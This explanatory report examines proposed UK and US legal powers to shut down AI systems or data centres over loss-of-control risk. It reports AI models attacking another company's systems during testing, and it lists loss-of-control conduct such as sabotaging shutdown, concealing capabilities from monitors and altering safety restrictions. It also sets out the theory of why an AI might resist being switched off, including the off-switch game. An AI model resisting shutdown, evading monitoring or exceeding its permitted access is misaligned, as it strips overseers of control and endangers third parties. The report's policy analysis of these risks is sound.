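# Whether the risk of losing control of advanced AI justifies state powers to cut off computing

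## What do loss of control and cutting off computing mean?

A shutdown power over artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's legal authority to order someone to stop an AI system or the computers that run it. The press calls it a "kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare it to the emergency systems that halt a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. In 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States proposed giving ministers or officials such powers. A main reason they gave was that a very capable AI system might escape human oversight and keep acting. Whether that reason justifies the powers depends a lot on exactly what they would shut down.

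### How developers make and run an AI model

An AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by feeding it huge quantities of text, images or audio and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by governments. Later rounds, which include fine-tuning, adjust the same weights for particular jobs and need much less hardware.

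Running a finished model is called inference. It happens every time someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, and it takes far less computing than training did. Many more places can therefore run a given system than could have created it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on whether American authorities could cut an AI system's electricity. A government could know every site capable of training a leading model and still not know where a copy of one was running.

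A model's weights are a file, so they can be copied. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, with or without its maker's consent. Some companies keep the file private and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone may download, and the maker cannot then switch off the copies.

A model on its own only produces outputs. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan towards a goal, work through many uncertain steps and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". It might create files, take actions on websites or hand tasks to other agents. An agent with a login can therefore do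 damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

### Data centres and the customers who share them

Most of this computing takes place in data centres, which are buildings full of servers. The British government's policy paper *Data centres* (2026) describes them as a hall of computing equipment together with the electricity supply, cooling, security and systems for coping with failures that keep it running. These facilities are expensive but cost less per machine at a large site, so most organisations share them. Some use colocation, putting their own servers in another company's building and paying for space and power. Others use cloud computing, renting processing and storage over the internet. A cloud customer may never learn which machine does the work, and the provider can divide one server among several customers or move a customer's work between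 machines.

The building that runs an AI model may therefore also hold patient records, email and financial systems belonging to people with no connection to the model. But some AI companies have very large sites to themselves, and the British paper treats "enterprise" data centres, which serve only their owner, as a separate category. The government plans to regulate most data centres once their computing load reaches one megawatt, but enterprise sites only once it reaches ten, presumably because fewer outsiders depend on them.

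According to the same paper, 28% of British businesses and 62% of large ones already rely on data centre services. In July 2022, two data centres serving a single National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave, and most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down. Shutting down a site shared by several customers would disrupt unrelated organisations at the same time.

### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

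The most useful definition of loss of control comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. It applies the term to situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the results are unintended and could be catastrophic. "Autonomous" excludes a tool that a person is steering, and "general-purpose" excludes systems such as a malfunctioning share-trading program.

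Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition and distinguish loss of control from two more familiar problems, misuse and malfunction. Misuse is a person doing harm with AI, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam emails. The company can close the fraudster's account. Malfunction is a system doing its job badly, as when a chatbot gives a patient misleading medical advice. The provider can correct or withdraw the chatbot. They point out that in both cases the authorities can order an owner to act. In a loss of control, the owner may no longer be able to obey. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of an agent that has escaped a contained environment without the knowledge of the company running it.

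Loss of control overlaps with other kinds of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies it as a malfunction, but a person could also release an agent on purpose and then fail to control it. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on what the best warning signs would be. Definitions also vary in scope. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains that some cover failures of current systems, while others cover only AI far more advanced than today's.

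That breadth has practical effects once a definition becomes law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US bill introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system, outside testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One listed example is a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission. An agent that turned off a safety setting to finish a chore faster would seem to qualify, even if nobody was harmed. The same incident would probably fall outside RAND's definition. A broad definition lets officials step in early, but it also means that more incidents count as emergencies.

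### Superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Nobody has built it. British legislative texts describe it by the threat it would pose to the state, with little about how intelligent it would be. Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, refers to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on the amendment, presents this as a definition of superintelligence in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. That reading is generous, because the phrase occurs in a list of dangers on which ministers would have to report, and the text states only that such systems include those "described as" superintelligent. The phrase does not affect when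 a minister could order a shutdown.

Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence uses another test. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers systems able to cause serious damage to national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned. Read literally, either test's wording could cover a system that was very good at hacking but mediocre at most other things.

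The incidents that people now argue about all involve systems short of superintelligence. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The best-known incident so far came five months later, when OpenAI's models attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Such models do some things better than nearly any person and fail at others, so a system need not be superintelligent to get somewhere its makers did not want it to be. Success in stopping today's systems would also be only weak evidence that engineers could stop a much more capable one.

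### Orders to developers and orders to infrastructure

People who argue about a "kill switch" often mean different things by it. One is a developer order, which goes to the company that makes or offers the model. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down altogether. A developer can stop the model wherever it controls the model's operation, without disrupting other customers in the same data centres, but it cannot stop copies outside its control, whether someone downloaded them lawfully or stole them.

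An infrastructure order goes to whoever runs the data centre, the network or the electricity supply. Sobel's amendment would allow such orders by letting the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems "used or deployed" by them. An infrastructure order can be used against a copy of a system whose developer is unwilling or unable to help. But the authorities first have to find the right building, and a cloud provider may not know which of its customers' machines are running the system. If the authorities cannot identify the right machines, unrelated customers lose their services as well.

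Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with a power cut as the last and least precise resort. These are the rungs at which a government might have to compel somebody:

| Where the stop happens | Who has to act | What else may stop |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer | Every product built on that model |
| The data centre | The site's operator | The work of other customers in the building |
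| The network | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | Online services that use the same connections |
| The electricity supply | The utility or grid operator | Anything on the same supply that lacks backup power |

Infrastructure orders can be narrow, however. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and that a network company can block one address or many. How narrow an order can be depends mostly on how much the authorities know. People arguing about a kill switch may disagree less than they think if its defenders are picturing a developer's control panel and its critics are picturing a hospital's servers.

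### How the idea entered politics

The first prominent calls were about training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this far too weak. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *TIME* the same month, he called for shutting down all large training runs and the big clusters of chips behind them, with a falling ceiling on the computing that anyone could use for training. Both proposals aimed to prevent dangerous systems from being developed. California's SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the legislature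 passed in August 2024, also provided for the emergency shutdown of existing systems. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to be capable of a prompt "full shutdown", covering training as well as every copy and derivative under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off the resources on which a customer trained or ran models. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown, and the state's attorney general would have had to go to court for an injunction.

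Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In Britain, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing. By the autumn of 2026 there were proposals in both Houses of Parliament and in Congress. The recent initiatives listed by Feldgoise and colleagues include a September 2026 executive order in which Newsom set out to advance an AI kill switch. Several of the new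 proposals go further than SB 1047 because they would let the government order a shutdown.

### The question as a chain

The argument for such a power depends on five claims, each of which has to hold reasonably well: AI systems resist or escape their operators, or soon might; cutting off computing would stop a system that did; existing law and milder measures are not enough; the power would do more good than harm, even counting shutdowns wrongly ordered when there was no emergency; and a state that holds the power can be kept from abusing it. The strength of these claims may well differ between developer orders and infrastructure orders. The first two are also in tension, because a more capable system is more dangerous if control is lost but less likely to be running in one known building when the order arrives.

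## What shutdown powers have been proposed?

The leading British proposal would let a minister shut down data centres as well as AI systems. MPs and peers from outside the government have tried to add it to a government bill on cyber security. The leading American proposal, a bill written by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let an official give orders only to companies that offer AI systems to customers. The two proposals' definitions differ so much that one could cover an emergency that the other does not, and possibly neither covers the best-known incident so far.

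### Sobel's amendment in the Commons

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would tighten the security rules for British data centres, essential services and some digital firms. Alex Sobel's amendment to the bill, new clause 12 (NC12), had eleven other sponsors by 3 June 2026: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent.

NC12 would allow ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers". The Secretary of State could direct the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system only under those regulations. Under Sobel's text, the regulations "may" confer the powers, so a government that disliked the idea could accept the clause and then not use it.

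With the regulations in place, the Secretary of State would decide alone. The clause requires neither a court's approval nor a technical body's advice. The minister must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that all of the following are true:

- There is a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system, which broadly means one that essential services rely on.
- An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused the compromise or contributed to it.
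- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

"Reasonable grounds" means evidence that would persuade a sensible person at the time. This standard is much lower than proof, so a minister could act lawfully and later turn out to be wrong.

A compromise is easy to establish. The bill's definition includes any unauthorised access and anything that harms a system's reliability, and a government amendment in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) repeats it. Whether the power can be used therefore depends mainly on "catastrophic risk". NC12 defines this as a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes: large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant degradation of national security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Those outcomes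 are extreme, but the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe there is a reasonable likelihood of contributing to one of them. Each qualifier is sensible by itself, but together they leave a lot of room for judgement.

The clause is stricter about timing because it requires the compromise to have already happened. If a developer discovered that its model could copy itself onto outside servers, the minister would have no grounds to act until a relevant system had been compromised. This is a problem for anyone who mainly worries about a system too capable to stop once it escapes.

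NC12 also covers much more than loss of control. It applies to compromises that AI brings about by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", although most people describe it in the terms of Computer Weekly's headline, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. It would cover a criminal gang's use of an AI model to help black out a city, even if the model worked exactly as instructed. Superintelligence is not part of the test and appears only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months.

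The phrase "used or deployed", by contrast, leaves out models that a company runs only for its own researchers. NC12 defines the phrase as made available to a substantial number of individuals in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. Because the phrase is part of the emergency test, this gap affects data centre shutdowns as well as orders against particular AI systems. Developers usually run their newest models internally for some time before release, and a model that nobody outside the company has tried is a plausible cause for concern.

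The regulations would also have to impose duties on the operators of data centres where companies train, deploy or run AI. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure communication channels for the minister to use, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. NC12 defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which would probably include a spam filter. The duties could therefore apply to most commercial data centres, including many that have never held an advanced model.

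Anyone who broke these requirements would commit an offence, although NC12 sets no sentence for it. The regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister designated, intervene if they reasonably believed that an offence had happened or was about to happen. Either could close premises, turn off systems, or take "any other action necessary" to control the risk. The clause does not explicitly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown direction. Ignoring one would be an offence only if the regulations made obeying such directions one of the operators' duties.

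The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 together with nearly twenty other new clauses, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs did not add it to the bill. The government's majority also voted down, by 255 to 77, a clause that would only have required a published strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

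### Lord Clement-Jones's version in the Lords

In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised clause with Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative. The clause, published in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), shares much of its wording with Sobel's but differs in important ways.

The revised clause applies to "AI providers" as well as to data centre operators. An AI provider is anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale, which means offering it to many people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. Sobel's version reaches an AI system through the data centre that uses or deploys it, while Clement-Jones's version would let the minister give orders directly to the company, even if it served its British users from servers in another country. On paper this is a developer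 order in the full sense, though a foreign company might not comply.

The Lords text also narrows the gap for models used only inside a laboratory. The emergency can come from an AI system "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale", and a model used privately within a company still operates from a data centre. However, the power to shut down an AI system covers only systems deployed on a substantial scale. To stop an unreleased model, the minister would have to close the whole data centre, which is the least precise of the minister's powers.

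Clement-Jones supplied the penalties that Sobel had left out. A data centre operator or AI provider that failed to meet its duties could face an unlimited fine, and an individual could go to prison for up to two years after a trial in a higher court, or up to six months after a summary trial. Adding the penalties subsection moved the later subsections down by one, but nobody updated the cross-references. The duty to give a company written notice and tell it about its right to go to court therefore refers to the subsection on penalties instead of the one on closing premises. Lawyers could easily fix the error, and would need to because it affects one of the few protections in the clause.

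Two other clauses on the same list would also let the state stop an AI system, but at an earlier point. One, proposed by Clement-Jones alone, would give powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute could set safety standards for certain "frontier" systems, inspect them and their developers, and require a provider or operator to suspend or restrict a system that failed the standards. These powers would apply where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities, even if no compromise had happened. Ministers would decide which systems counted as frontier, based on the computing used to train them, their capabilities or other criteria.

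The other clause, from Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding, would set "red lines". Any AI product that counted as a "relevant digital service" under the existing cyber rules would need the institute's approval before anyone could offer it in Britain. Its maker would have to show that the product could not, among other things, evade human oversight or shutdown, replicate itself, or acquire computing power to a risky extent. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a general-purpose model lacks an ability, so the clause, if applied strictly, would work more like a ban on most advanced models than an emergency power.

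### What ministers offered instead

The UK government rejected a kill switch for AI while seeking other new powers. On 4 September 2026, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. A week later, they rejected a last-resort kill switch. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, attributes the decision to the government's view that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere.

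Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that others thought the proposal too modest because emergency powers would still leave British firms dependent on foreign technology.

By 26 August ministers had proposed a power of their own, to give "vendor-related directions". The minister could order an organisation that carries on an essential activity, or supplies one, to stop using another company's goods or services. The minister could do so only if they considered that there was a risk to national security and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The wording does not mention AI but is broad enough to include it. A minister could order an electricity company to stop using a particular AI model, wherever its developer was based, but the model would keep running for everyone else. Ministers would first have to name the organisation,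 or its type, in regulations approved by both Houses. In urgent cases they could make the regulations immediately, but these would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them.

On 19 October the government added a clause on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause goes much further, giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for any that refused. Smith says a developer could count as a "critical supplier" simply because an energy company or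 data centre used its model, even an open-weight one. Smith's main complaint is that the clause was added at the last substantive stage for amendments, with about a day for debate.

Both descriptions may well be right, because a power to investigate incidents needs some way to make companies cooperate. Neither includes a power to order a system shut down. The government seems to have settled on investigating what went wrong, testing models and protecting the most important customers.

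Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a further major vote on the bill was due on 24 November. Ministers oppose the last-resort clause, so it is unlikely to succeed at any stage. Even if peers insisted on it, the government could use its Commons majority to remove it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The draft his office posted, dated 13 July, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

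Two thresholds limit which companies the Secretary could give orders to. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices. California's SB 1047 had a similar threshold. The company, including its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. It must offer the technology to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. An organisation that provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

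These conditions apply to a small number of large businesses. Those could include a big software or cloud company that builds another firm's model into its own products, because Lieu's definition covers anyone who operates "a system that incorporates" the technology. A developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them would tend to fall outside the conditions, although its models might be just as capable. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so the dollar figures are starting points. One factor to consider in these updates is how developers make their weights available, which suggests that Lieu saw the problem with open-weight models and left it to the agency.

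The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these counts, provided that it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning exercises in which people deliberately probe a system for dangerous behaviour:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
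- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario

Only the item on deaths and damage requires harm to have occurred. The item on sabotage does not specify who commits it, so an employee who blocked a shutdown would trigger it, as would a model that did so.

Lieu defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues an unintended goal. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions, disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context", subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Someone drafting a definition from current research would probably choose much the same examples, but the problem is that Lieu's definition sets no minimum level of seriousness.

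Lieu relies on the choice of remedy to keep the power in proportion. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Suspending one account might be enough, but the Secretary could also order the company to stop inference for all users or shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider requiring companies to build in intermediate steps, such as slowing a system, cutting its computing, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an older version. NC12 contains no comparable provisions.

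A company under a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, on site if necessary. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse and gives investigators something to examine, but it also means the dangerous file still exists.

Companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other breaches, such as failing to maintain the means of shutting a system down. At $20 million a day, a company just above the revenue threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. The fine would be a much smaller share of revenue for one of the largest developers, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it.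 That seems slow for a bill about emergencies, since the Secretary cannot order a halt without knowing about the incident.

Two other bills in Congress are related to Lieu's: S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Kean in the House. Like H.R. 9917, they will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In California, Governor Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 to advance a kill switch. A governor's order mainly directs the state's own agencies, so a duty on private companies backed by fines would probably still need legislation of the kind Newsom vetoed in 2024.

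### The main texts compared

The table leaves out the red-lines clause, which concerns approval before release, and the October clause, which concerns inspection and testing.

| Proposal | Target | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's NC12 | Data centres, and AI systems they use or deploy | An existing compromise, linked to AI, that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State, on reasonable grounds | An offence with no stated sentence |
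| Clement-Jones's last-resort clause | Data centres, and AI systems deployed on a substantial scale | As in NC12, but the AI need only operate from a data centre | Secretary of State, on reasonable grounds | A fine, up to two years in prison, or both |
| Clement-Jones's AI Security Institute clause | Providers and operators of certain frontier systems | A material risk to essential activities, and failure to meet a safety standard | AI Security Institute | Left to regulations |
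| Government's vendor-related directions | Organisations that carry on or supply essential activities | A national security risk from another company's product | Secretary of State or Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | The bill's existing penalties |
| Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that offer costly AI systems to others | A covered incident outside structured testing | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order |

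The British last-resort clauses require a much graver danger than the American bill does, but allow a much cruder response. A system that did no damage could trigger Lieu's bill, though the resulting order would have to be correspondingly mild. A British minister might wait too long to close a data centre, while an American official would often have legal grounds to interfere with an AI company's business.

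### How the texts would apply to the July 2026 incident

Supporters of Lieu's bill have promoted it by citing the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face during internal testing, so it is fair to judge the bill's wording by that incident.

If the same attack happened on British computers under NC12, it would count as a compromise, but the minister would have to connect it to a system that essential services relied on. That connection is possible because Hugging Face distributes models and data to a great many organisations, but it is not obvious. The minister would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the attack threatened large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or severe harm to life. An intrusion into one company's pipelines would not normally meet that standard unless officials had reason to think it was spreading. If the version under test was not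 yet available to the public or to essential services, NC12 would not apply to even a severe attack, because the version would not have been "used or deployed".

Clement-Jones's version removes that last obstacle, because the models were presumably running in a data centre, but the other two would remain. If the minister overcame them, the only option for an unreleased model would be to close the data centre.

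H.R. 9917 looks more promising at first because it requires no catastrophe. OpenAI easily passes the revenue test, and its leading models very probably pass the one on computing costs. But the bill also requires that a company make "such technology" available to third parties, and it is unclear what that phrase covers. If it means the particular model, a model still in internal testing falls outside the bill. If it means AI systems of that general size, OpenAI qualifies because of the products it already sells, and the Secretary's powers extend to its unreleased models too. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue for the first.

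The exclusion for testing is a bigger problem because, taken literally, it covers an incident that began as an internal test. There is a good reason for the exclusion, since developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it and would do so less if every alarming result could bring a federal order. The Secretary's best argument would be that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that a model attacking another company's systems has left any such environment. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that its staff were still running a structured test when things went wrong. A court might side with the Secretary, but the dispute would begin when speed mattered most.

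Even then, the Secretary would have to identify a covered incident. The damage was presumably far below $100 million, so the incident would have to involve concealment, sabotage of a shutdown instruction or a loss-of-control scenario. If the models pursued the goal their testers had set, but in a way the testers had not foreseen, it is debatable whether they had an unintended *goal*. The listed examples would help the Secretary if the models had altered their restrictions or subverted the monitoring.

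The gap doesn't show careless drafting by Lieu, since the posted text is dated before the incident became public and is aimed at products that customers are using. But the Secretary could not close the gap alone, because the annual rule-making covers the definitions of companies and technologies but not that of "covered incident." Congress could probably close it with a short amendment that excludes testing only while its effects stay within systems that the developer controls or has permission to use.

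The two British clauses most relevant to the July incident include no emergency shutdown power. The AI Security Institute clause would let inspectors examine a developer's testing practices before anything escaped, and the government's October clause is meant for investigating how an AI cyber incident happened.

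## How does the argument from loss of control to a shutdown power run?

Supporters of shutdown powers have made their case mainly in speeches, press releases and short articles. Put together, their statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. A capable AI system may act against the people who operate it.
2. The harm could be catastrophic and perhaps irreversible.
3. The company responsible may be unable to stop the system in time, or unwilling to.
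4. Cutting off the system's computing would stop it, or at least limit the damage.
5. The legal authority and the equipment for a shutdown must exist before the emergency does.

They conclude that the state should have the power to order a shutdown, and should take it now.

### The supporters' case for each premise

Lieu and the bill's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, treat the first premise as already proven. In their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they point to the attack on Hugging Face, and Lieu warns that powerful systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". Two weeks later, Lieu called the bill even more urgent. By then, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies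 during security tests.

Supporters differ widely on the scale of the harm. Sobel told *The Telegraph*, in remarks republished by ControlAI, that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike". Clement-Jones talks about harm to services such as electricity and transport. In TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, he calls the shutdown power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it can compromise critical national infrastructure. His version is much easier to defend because it doesn't require superintelligence, but it largely gives up the claim that the harm would be irreversible, since engineers can usually restore electricity after a blackout.

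On the third premise, Lieu and Moran stress that companies may be unable to act, because no law requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. Sobel puts more weight on companies' motives, accusing them in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* of "recklessly racing" towards a technology that their own chief executives have called an extinction risk. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who backs the bill, weakens this premise a little when he argues in Lieu and Moran's announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If so, companies already have a commercial reason to build good off switches.

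Supporters mostly assert the fourth premise without arguing for it. Sobel and Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, both talk of being able to "pull the plug", but neither explains how that would work against a system with copies in several places.

They argue the fifth in more detail. In the *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* on 2 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Sobel told MPs that most of the public would be surprised to learn that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre, and called the power "an essential first step in preparedness". Equipment takes time to install and staff need practice, so NC12 would require both in advance. Lieu and Moran add that the US Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. That episode supports their complaint about improvisation, but it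 also shows that the government could shut the models down under existing law.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The worry behind the first premise is older than the field of AI. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but did not find this very reassuring. The modern argument is that a machine could have a reason to prevent people from turning it off even if nobody had given it anything like a survival instinct.

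Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, which makes self-preservation useful to it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals (goals that are useful for reaching something else), such as staying switched on, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. "Goal" here means only that the machine ranks some outcomes above others and picks actions accordingly, so the argument does not depend on whether the machine has feelings.

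In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds two gaps in this argument. First, a machine may have many goals, including respecting what people want. Self-preservation could help with some goals and conflict with that one, so the argument can't show that the machine would resist shutdown without specifying its goals and their weights. Second, many goals would be harder to achieve after a catastrophe that destroyed humanity, so a machine with those goals would have a reason to let itself be stopped before it happened.

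The first gap seems to me the more serious one for shutdown powers.

The second matters less, because NC12 and Lieu's bill both cover harms far short of human extinction, such as an attack on the electricity grid, and a machine could cause such harm without disrupting its own plans.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a designer could remove the incentive to resist. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, a number that is positive if the action would be good for the human and negative if it would be bad. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U, only the odds. It has three options:

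- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth E[U], the average value of U given those odds
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and defer to the human, who can allow it or press the off switch

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. In symbols, it yields max(U, 0), meaning whichever is larger, and its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The averages must follow the same pattern:

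E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring is never worse than either of the other two options, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U might be positive but might also be negative.

Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

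The off switch is worth having from the robot's side because it lets a human stop the bad actions and allow the good ones. This holds even when an action looks good on average. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once would be worth 4 on average, but deferring to a human who switches the robot off in the bad case, for a value of 0, would be worth 6.

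The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the switch were triggered at random, deferring would have no advantage over the better of the other two options.

### When the result fails

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure that U, the value of its action to the human, is +10, the human can only agree or stop it by mistake, and any chance of a mistake makes it better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the human never errs.

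Human error can also change what an uncertain robot should do. The original paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the worked example, if the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 4.6 instead of 6, which is still the best option. Above an error rate of about 43%, the robot should switch itself off. A more confident robot should tolerate less human error. If it put the chance of +10 at 0.9, acting at once would be worth 7, which would beat deferring if the human erred more than about 18% of the time. These figures assume the same error rate in every case, whereas the original paper makes errors rarer when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human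 error.

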